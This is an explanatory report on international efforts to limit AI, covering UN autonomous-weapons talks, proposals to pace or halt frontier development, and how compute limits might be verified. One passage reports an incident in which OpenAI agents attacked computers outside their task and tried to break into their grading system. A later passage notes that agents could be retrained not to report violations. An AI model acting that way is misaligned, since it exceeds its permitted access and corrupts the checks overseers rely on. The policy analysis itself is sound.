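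The United States rejects fixed thresholds for human control, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* explains, and Russia would leave the methods to each state. Both are right that weapons vary, and a rule that suits a missile defence gun would be reckless for a drone over a city. But if each government interprets the standard for itself, none can show that another has broken it. Compliance would be hard to check in any case, because a drone has the same body, camera and chip whether or not its software waits for a person to approve an attack. Such drones are therefore among the technologies whose military uses are hardest to recognise and limit.

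### The review conference of November 2026

Delegations arrived in Geneva with very different plans. The figures come from the conference papers as 日本時事新聞 summarised them.

| Plan | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
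| Compromise proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | A document of undecided legal force | 2028 | 10 a year |

The seven countries argued that negotiators should settle the remaining disputes as they wrote the protocol, instead of repeating the same discussions. Around 100 states supported binding rules, according to a Reuters report in Khaama Press, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

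The American paper argued against a binding treaty on practical grounds. Governments can revise a non-binding document as technology changes and act on it at once, without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. The paper added that autonomy in weapons can reduce danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown it needed new legal limits. Russia's delegation had made a similar argument in September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. India, less hostile, asked for more time and warned against stigmatising new technology. All of these governments have or want such weapons, which explains why their arguments hardly change, though it does not make those arguments wrong.

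Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so members agreed that the experts would "elaborate" a document instead, the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will meet for two sessions a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and in 2028 will recommend whether members should adopt the document as a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to binding rules was "still open", Anews reported. However, the experts must also make that recommendation by consensus, so any state that blocked negotiations in 2026 can block a protocol in 2028. The new mandate does go further in one respect, because the group will write a whole document and not just its elements.

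The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and few states have voted against its resolutions on autonomous weapons. It passed the first in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States voted for both. In 2025, after Trump's return, it voted against a third, which passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee called on CCW members to move to negotiations, by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. These resolutions are not binding, so states give up little by voting for them. In September only 76 states had said that they were ready to start negotiating.

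States may be able to get round the blockage without leaving the convention. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign coalition, points to Article 8, under which a majority of members (65 or more) can call a conference on a new protocol. Seventy of the 76 willing states were members, and in September Panama suggested exploring the idea. Opponents could still insist that the conference work by consensus, which would let them block a protocol at the last stage.

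### Promises outside the convention

In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which covers all military uses of AI, from logistics to targeting.

| Summit | States that endorsed the final text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
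| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

Russia signed none of the three texts. The texts became more specific as fewer countries signed them. The first was a general call to use military AI responsibly, while the one from A Coruña had 20 principles on human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and sharing information about national oversight. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the governments there as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, and most of them did not sign the text even though it had no legal force.

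The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the 2023 summit in The Hague, and almost 60 states have endorsed it. They pledge to review weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, train staff, test systems throughout their life and build in ways to switch them off. Breaking Defense reported that American officials based the declaration on Pentagon policies, so it contained little that the US armed forces had not already adopted. China and Russia have not endorsed it. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that passage when it revised the text in November 2023.

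A year later, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had already made this commitment in 2022, but China had not. It was an easy promise because neither leader wanted a machine to order a launch. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system of the 1980s, built to order retaliation if an attack killed the leadership, kept a duty crew in a bunker. The Lima statement does not address the harder question of how far AI may shape the decision, for example by reading satellite warnings or ranking options for a president who has ten minutes to choose, and neither country can inspect the other's command software. The statement matters more as a sign that the two governments could agree on even a sentence about military AI, two years before their incident channel.

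A wider discussion opened at the United Nations in June 2026, when governments held their first informal exchanges there on AI in the military domain. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) identifies a chance to bring the scattered initiatives into one forum, but notes that the great powers are reluctant to make norms together.

### Blinding lasers: a ban before the weapon spread

The CCW has once banned a weapon before any army had used it widely. In October 1995 its members adopted a protocol against laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. China was then offering a portable blinding laser for sale, and the United States had several in development. The ICRC had gathered doctors and lawyers to describe what the weapons would do to soldiers, and the Pentagon dropped its opposition to a ban a few weeks before the vote. The protocol had 111 parties by May 2026,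 including the United States, Russia and China. No army has used such lasers on a large scale since.

The ban on blinding lasers took little away from armies. They kept their laser range-finders and target markers, because the protocol covers only weapons designed to blind and excuses accidental injury from other lasers. Blinding an enemy is also a minor advantage compared with killing him or destroying his vehicle. A ban on autonomous weapons would take away a larger advantage and more equipment that armies want to keep. The experts rejected a definition based on what a weapon was designed for and chose one based on what it can do, which is harder to evade but covers far more equipment. Activists also say that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), so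 it may be too late for a ban before deployment. A narrow protocol, perhaps only against autonomous weapons that target people, would most closely resemble the laser ban.

### Landmines: a treaty without the great powers

Campaigners often cite the landmine ban as the model for negotiating outside the CCW, which decides by consensus. In May 1996 CCW members tightened their rules on anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every willing government to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. Negotiators met in Oslo under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for exceptions, above all for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

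Members of the Mine Ban Treaty destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade almost stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to around 3,500 in 2013, partly because several wars ended and old minefields were cleared. The United States never joined, but it made no new anti-personnel mines after 1997 and for many years hardly used any, which suggests that a treaty can influence a state outside it.

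Russia, which had never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, laid mines across a large part of Ukraine after 2022, and the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024. As the threat from Russia returned, its neighbours Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 and had left the treaty by the end of February 2026. Ukraine declared that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not let a state's withdrawal take effect while it is at war. Mine casualties worldwide rose above 6,000 in 2024, with the most in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which had joined. Jervis's account of the security dilemma would predict the withdrawals, because the states that left had the most to lose from an opponent that kept the weapon.

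A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States and Russia would start from a weaker position than the mine ban did. Armies could replace mines with other ways of holding ground, but autonomy has become more useful during the war in Ukraine, because a drone that can finish an attack alone can still hit its target when jamming cuts the link to its pilot. A treaty could still have some of the mine ban's effects. Members could refuse to buy or sell banned weapons, and companies that supply several armies might decide that making them was not worth the trouble. Its terms could also be stricter than those of any text that needs American and Russian consent. Diplomats quoted by Vårt Land in 2021 doubted that a ban among states that do not make the weapons would matter much, and 日本時事新聞 objects that it would bind Japan but not its armed neighbours.

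Ukraine's position hints at the terms a threatened state might accept. It was among the states that supported a new CCW protocol or were open to one in November, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), even though it had suspended the mine ban the year before. Russia could help write a protocol and still not join it, but Ukraine's side would not be the only one to have agreed to its limits.

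## What limits on AI development have been proposed?

Diplomats in Geneva have been debating how armies may use AI, but proposals to limit how fast or how far anyone develops it have come mostly from researchers and company executives. The table lists these proposals from least to most restrictive.

| Proposal | Who would join | What it would limit | Unit | What the parties would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
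| Technical exchange | United States and China | Nothing | None | Each other's testing and safety methods |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Any willing state, on China's initiative | Nothing | None | Shared technology and a say in rules |
| Pacing | Companies in democracies, then perhaps China | How fast AI improves, above all when AI does the research | Days of delay, or a threshold for automated research | Time for safety work |
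| International inspectorate | States with advanced developers | Training and release of the largest models | Capability or compute | Evidence that rivals keep to the same rules |
| Joint laboratory | Member states | Who may build advanced AI | One permitted developer | A share of the benefits |
| Halt | United States and China, then everyone else | Large training runs, chip clusters and some research | FLOP and H100-equivalents | Assurance that nobody is building superintelligence |

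### Exchange without limits

MacCarthy and Schonander want American and Chinese experts to compare safety methods without bargaining. Their short agenda would cover AI that helps people mount cyberattacks or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures such as defective code that could damage critical infrastructure. They would leave out export controls, China's access to American models and China's support for openly published model weights. Chinese companies use open models to spread their technology at home and abroad, so Beijing would see pressure to stop as an attempt to hold China back.

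One precedent is the 2024 Biden–Xi statement on keeping people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government had its own reasons for wanting this, so diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The approach suits dangers that both sides already want to avoid. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Chinese developers could probably fix that by borrowing a technique, without falling behind in the AI race.

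Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China, proposes a more formal version in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*. He wants senior officials to meet every quarter in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, while working groups continue between meetings. He adds nuclear command systems, financial stability and job losses to the agenda, but doubts that politics in the two countries will allow it.

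Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The proposal emphasizes sharing technology and coordinating rules, and contains no limit on what anyone may build. Dodge and Hochberg see it as a rival to the British and American AI safety institutes, in which Beijing would set the terms. A year after Li's speech, MacCarthy and Schonander still described it as a proposal. It could appeal to poorer countries, which would gain more from low-cost access to models than from joint safety tests.

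### Slowing the pace

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces better AI. The tools needed to slow this development do not yet exist.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, try to define pacing. They would first set thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, so they recommend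 preparations that would be useful either way, such as better technology for verifying agreements. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain time and a stronger position in negotiations.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system grading them. He feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense to him because researchers could not learn much about these dangers from the weaker models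 of the time. He thinks they can learn more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan would first place outside evaluators inside each company, with almost the same access as its staff. Anthropic has already accepted this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with an exemption from antitrust law. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, he offers China four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on self-improvement, which he models on the missile limits in the SALT agreements.

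Amodei doubts that the last step will go far. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he calls a global pause unlikely and admits that an international standards body would be hard to give "real teeth". In the meantime, he wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible so that they can slow down without losing it. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wants Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad.

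*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would let the US government block risky training and would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A fixed wait matters more as research speeds up. If a new model needs 120 days to help produce its successor, a 75-day wait stretches the cycle to 195 days, so the company completes about two cycles a year instead of three. If AI cuts the 120 days to 15, the same wait limits the company to about four cycles a year instead of 24. The real effect would be smaller because older models could keep working during the wait.

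Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This suggests that one company acting alone can do little to delay them.

Critics object to different parts of the plan. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the chip controls and most of the proposed law, but thinks that even the best practices Anthropic promotes are far from adequate. He also thinks the company speeds up the race by running near the front of it. Aditya Sinha argues in the New Indian Express column that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time.

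Sinha tests Amodei's plan against a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI and doubt about whether the prize exists. In some conditions both players pause, in others both race, and in others both would like to pause but fear betrayal. In another case the leader pauses while the laggard sprints, as Amodei expects China to do. In the model, this case ends if the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its chip supply is cut. Amodei gives chips three paragraphs and the sharing of incident data with Beijing one sentence. If the model is roughly right, he has the proportions backwards, because evidence of dangerous incidents is what might change Chinese leaders' minds.

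Sinha adds that SALT is a poor model because nobody can yet measure a rate of self-improvement from outside a data centre. He also argues that every instrument meant to slow China would slow India, which he places third in the race. This point applies to most of these proposals.

### An inspectorate or a single laboratory

Pacing among companies depends on their goodwill or on national law, so others have proposed an international authority. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that superintelligence would probably need oversight by something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Any project above a certain level of capability or compute would have to admit the agency's inspectors, pass audits and accept restrictions on release. They also suggested limiting how much frontier AI capability could grow each year, three years before Amodei proposed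 his speed limit.

The IAEA is an imperfect model for AI inspections because its inspectors mainly check states without nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the laboratories of the two leading countries, which is closer to asking Washington and Moscow in 1968 to open their weapons laboratories.

Other proposals take CERN as their model. European states founded the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva in 1954 to build machines that none of them could easily afford alone. A modest "CERN for AI" would pool money for research without restricting anyone. The strictest version is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. It would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits. This would end the race by leaving a single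 developer, much as the Baruch Plan of 1946 would have done for nuclear energy. But CERN's members gave up nothing of commercial or military value by pooling their physics research, whereas the United States and China would have to shut down the most advanced work at their leading AI companies.

Dodge and Hochberg warn against rewarding members with technology. President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" offer spread nuclear materials and training for civilian use, and some of both ended up in weapons programmes. The warning applies most to a joint laboratory that gives model weights to its members. It applies less to an inspectorate, which could offer members hosted access to models without sharing the weights.

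### A complete halt

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe, and that it could wipe out humanity. Their agreement would stop general AI from becoming more capable until superintelligence can be made safe, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

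Article I forbids each party to build superintelligence or to allow work that materially advances towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so the draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

Article III creates a technical body to oversee the rules and an Executive Council above it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries would join to gain security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, or to avoid sanctions and the loss of access to AI chips. Taiwan, which makes most of these chips, could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it does under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

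Article IV limits how much computation can be used to train a model. This is a substitute for limiting what the model can do, which nobody can reliably predict before training.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code and data in advance and uses only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both agree in writing |
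| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, though the technical body can make exceptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. The 10,000-chip cluster in the opening section's worked example would reach the banned level in about a day and a half. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1922 naval treaty and START also set caps below what the parties already had. Navies could sink surplus battleships, but many of these models are public and will stay in use, so the draft caps their further training instead.

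Article V would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep the chips at a site declared to the technical body. The limit also applies to smaller groups of chips linked by fast connections. Governments would have 120 days to find such clusters, move them to declared sites and register them, and would have to update the register at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and could not scrap any without supervision.

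The cluster limit supports the training thresholds by slowing down large runs. Sixteen H100s, the largest legal cluster, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At full speed they need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Secretly reaching 10²⁴ in 100 days, at 40% of top speed, would take about 290 H100s, or more than 18 such clusters working together. That hardware would cost only about $9 million at 2025 prices and make up less than 0.002% of the world's stock in May 2026, so inspectors could easily miss it. This is partly why a low threshold for the ban is useful, since a secret run slightly above it would still produce a model weaker than many already in public use. A run 100 times as large, at the same speed and in the same time, would take 29,000 hidden chips.

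Later articles provide for surprise inspections, dispute settlement and action against violators. Article VIII bans research that would produce more capable general AI or make compliance with the treaty harder to check. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because models improve through better algorithms as well as more compute. They hope the ban can be narrow, and that it will be enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services.

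Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government would sign all of this now, so they propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and moving to stricter steps as political support grows. They also warn against delay and want limits in place before companies train a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control how people use it as well. The US–China incident channel would be a natural early step, though the warning about delay also applies to it.

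They acknowledge that the agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also give governments powers to monitor researchers and chips, which an authoritarian leader could abuse. They argue that the present course is worse in this respect, since it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

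### The case against a halt

Dodge and Hochberg argue against any AI arms control on the grounds that China would cheat. They base this on the historical record, in which Germany broke the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union broke several others, while democracies kept their word because their own courts and legislatures held them to it. They also think counting and capping is the wrong method for AI, because the same equipment has both harmless and harmful uses.

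Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, the United States and China would check each other's compliance through joint inspections and their own intelligence services, without assuming good faith. They would count chips, which are expensive and specialised, and which advanced developers need by the thousand. Dodge and Hochberg recommend strict controls on the same chips, including those already in use around the world. If Western governments can track chips well enough to deny them to China, they can probably count many of them for a treaty too. But the evidence on tracking is discouraging for both plans. Dodge and Hochberg report that prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and that a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking such chips through cloud services. They also point out that the same chips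 can do anything, which is a harder problem because inspectors must find out what the chips are computing as well as where they are.

Better algorithms would weaken the draft's limits over time, as they would any fixed cap on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third every year. To keep pace, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100 chips to five after one year and to less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven.

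The research ban is meant to address this, and the draft also lets the head of the technical body tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so either Washington or Beijing could keep a limit too loose by refusing. The ban has probably become harder to enforce since 2025. Enforcement relied on the small number of people with the necessary skills, but AI systems now do part of the research, and the draft allows existing models to keep running. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem, writing that once AI could substantially automate its own development, controls would have to cover the use of models as well as their training, which would require more invasive measures.

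A halt would also sacrifice benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he rejects a pause as both infeasible and undesirable. The draft's exceptions for medical technology would preserve some of these benefits, but not the discoveries that more capable general models might make. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%, and Scher and colleagues consider 10% unacceptable. They disagree mainly about whether developers can make the risk very small by building carefully. Amodei thinks developers can, while Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to do so and that a mistake with superintelligence would leave no second chance.

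Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Trump puts the American lead at a year or more. Dodge and Hochberg think firm controls could lengthen it, and cite estimates that the West's hold on the chip chokepoints has a half-life of five to ten years. A lead of six months or a year matters much only if superintelligence is likely to arrive within that time, and people who expect that have the most reason to fear the disaster the treaty is meant to prevent.

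### What Washington and Beijing have said about slowing down

Trump rejected Amodei's plan within days of the September essay. He said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'*. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had endorsed the essay, but Sinha notes that none of them named a rate. The industry is also divided. In August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump and, by Sinha's account, stopped a plan for the industry to regulate itself.

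The president's tone has since softened. In early November, Reuters reported, he said that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month he spoke of joint guardrails with Xi but still opposed worldwide regulation. Amodei writes that the White House has also recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators in an agreement on AI. Americans are more worried than their government. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slow.

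Beijing has asked for cooperation on safety without offering to slow down. China has regulated generative AI since 2023, and MacCarthy and Schonander report that one of its technical advisory committees recently published a realistic account of weaknesses in Chinese models. But China's commerce ministry attacked Amodei's essay, Stan reported, and *Global Times*, a state-backed newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese AI and shutting China out of global rule-making. The newspaper's suspicion is understandable, since Amodei asked Washington to cut off China's chips in the same essay in which he hoped for Chinese cooperation.

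Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to threaten throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would come closer to meeting this objection, because China would have the same veto as the United States and both would stop at the same threshold, but American companies would keep the stronger models they had trained before it took effect.

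## Could anyone check that a limit on AI is being kept?

Neither the United States nor China is likely to stop at a shared threshold without evidence that the other has stopped too. No AI data centre has yet been inspected under a treaty, so people designing these checks have mostly started from nuclear inspections, which have been carried out for more than half a century.

### How nuclear inspectors keep count

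A state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare how much nuclear material it has and where. The IAEA then checks the declaration with methods that it calls safeguards, and most of these come down to book-keeping. For each part of a plant, inspectors work out:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals and production − shipments and losses − closing stock

Fuel assemblies are solid objects that inspectors can count one by one, so the difference between the recorded amount and the amount found should be exactly zero. It rarely is at plants that handle uranium or plutonium as gas, liquid or powder, because instruments have errors and some material sticks inside the pipes. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, 80 kilograms could go missing without showing up in the accounts.

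The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets a "significant quantity" for each material, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, so the plant's error could hide ten bombs' worth. For uranium-235 it is 25 kilograms in highly enriched uranium and 75 in low-enriched. How often inspectors need to visit depends on how fast a cheat could turn the material into bomb parts. The glossary puts this time at 7–10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), inspectors typically come every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material.

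Both standards are compromises. Monthly inspections are too infrequent for material already in metal form. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms of plutonium, half the IAEA's. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money, with a total verification budget of about $150 million in 2022.

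Between visits, inspectors rely on seals that show tampering and on cameras in storage rooms. If neither shows a disturbance, the last count still holds. During visits, they quickly check many containers to catch a large theft from a few, and precisely measure a random sample to catch small thefts from many. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detection. Surprise visits make it harder for a state to borrow material from another plant for inspection day or put out dummy fuel assemblies, two tricks the glossary lists.

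Iraq evaded this system without falsifying the accounts of its declared uranium. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had been working on enrichment at undeclared sites, and in undeclared buildings at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre, whose declared reactors they had visited regularly. The agency started to revise its methods in 1993 and in 1997 adopted a Model Additional Protocol, a further agreement that each state can choose to accept. States that accept it must report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and centrifuge workshops. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, and can take swabs almost anywhere in the country to look for stray nuclear particles. More than half of the states without nuclear weapons have accepted the protocol. The IAEA will not certify that a state has no hidden nuclear activity unless that state has accepted it.

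Even with the protocol, the IAEA has no systematic way to find a secret plant. Baker concludes that it depends on tips from national intelligence agencies, which inspectors can then turn into evidence that other governments will believe. Even false declarations help, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. For example, Syria told the agency that it had bought barite, a dense mineral, to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the agency thinks was very likely a reactor.

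Baker found no known major failure of inspections under the Additional Protocol. That is encouraging, although few states are known to have tried to cheat under it.

### Four claims to check

The gap between declared and undeclared sites carries over to AI. In a working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

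1. Developers trained and ran their declared models in the way they described.
2. Those declared activities obey the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large job in secret.
4. Nobody has an undeclared data centre, or a large scattered stock of chips under one owner's control.

Anyone cheating will exploit the weakest check, so even excellent monitoring of known data centres achieves little if others are easy to hide. The RAND team considers only "large-scale" computing, meaning thousands of top-end chips running for months. Checking anything smaller would intrude on ordinary businesses and perhaps home computers.

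The team describes six layers of verification, three that depend on equipment and three that depend on people. Each layer could in principle confirm all four claims.

### What equipment could reveal

Some evidence could come from the chips. Many already have secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. With stronger versions of these features, a chip could sign a record of each job, certifying that a particular model came from particular code and data. This would provide more evidence than any other method. However, the inspected state has the chips in its own buildings and may control the company that designed them. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's similar technologies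 in 2024. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Limited forms of verification exist. Britain's AI Security Institute has used current chips to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic, and the start-up Lucid Computing is building software that reports whether a chip is training a model or running a known one, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026). A pilot between partners is a much easier test than checking a government that wants to deceive.

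Inspectors could instead attach network taps, devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and compare it with what the declared job should produce. Taps can go onto chips already in use, and both sides can examine the design. But the fastest connections are inside the chipmaker's sealed equipment, so a complete tap would need redesigned hardware, and inspectors can learn little from encrypted traffic without the key. The RAND team still lists both the taps and the methods for analysing their data as open problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a simpler option that logs only the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world. This would supply raw evidence about known clusters but not hidden ones.

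The third technical layer combines sensors, such as power meters, with a test of the developer's honesty. Inspectors rerun random segments of a declared training run on a separate computer that they trust and see whether the results match. They then ask whether the declared work explains all the time for which the chips were running:

share of time explained = declared operations ÷ (chips × top speed × time × attainable share of top speed)

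Suppose a developer ran 10,000 H100s for 30 days. At a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the chips could have performed at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer declares 7.8 × 10²⁴, or 30% of that. If 30% was the best achievable on this job, the declared work accounts for all the chips' time. But if 45% was achievable, a third of the time is unexplained, and the developer could have used it for a secret run of 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Chips run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of top speed, depending on the job, so inspectors could easily misjudge the achievable share by this much. Matching the pattern of power use to the declared work would narrow the range, but nobody has a complete method yet. Free Times reported that Amodo Design, a British company, is developing the rerunning technique.

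### What people could reveal

Training a leading model takes a lot of people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. A whistleblower programme would let employees tell inspectors in private whether the parts of a declaration they know about are accurate. Employers would have to send many of their staff regularly to an office that the inspectors control, so that no one could tell which of them were whistleblowers. The programme would need no new technology, and it has precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023.

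Inspectors could also interview staff separately and compare their accounts, as the IAEA already does, though well-prepared liars might go undetected. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies, the sixth layer, can monitor a country without its permission by recruiting spies, intercepting messages and breaking into computers. The major powers surely do all of this to one another's AI companies now. The evidence is hard to share because publishing it can expose the source, and countries without strong agencies would have to trust what a rival or an ally told them.

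The RAND team calls the six layers largely independent, but the three human layers are less independent than the equipment layers. A government could weaken all three human layers at once by picking a small, loyal team and watching its families. AI is also reducing the number of potential witnesses, because agents now do work that needed a roomful of engineers when the team wrote. Developers could train those agents to report violations, but anyone cheating could retrain them not to. Even so, people would make the equipment harder to defeat. For instance, to plant a secret flaw in a chip design, a government would need help inside a company where software enforces several levels of approval for any change.

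### Following chips from the factory

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory divide enforcement into three tasks, according to where the chips are. New chips must enter a monitored site, chips at monitored sites must do only permitted work, and inspectors must find existing chips that nobody declared. The eight proposals they compared give most attention to the monitored sites.

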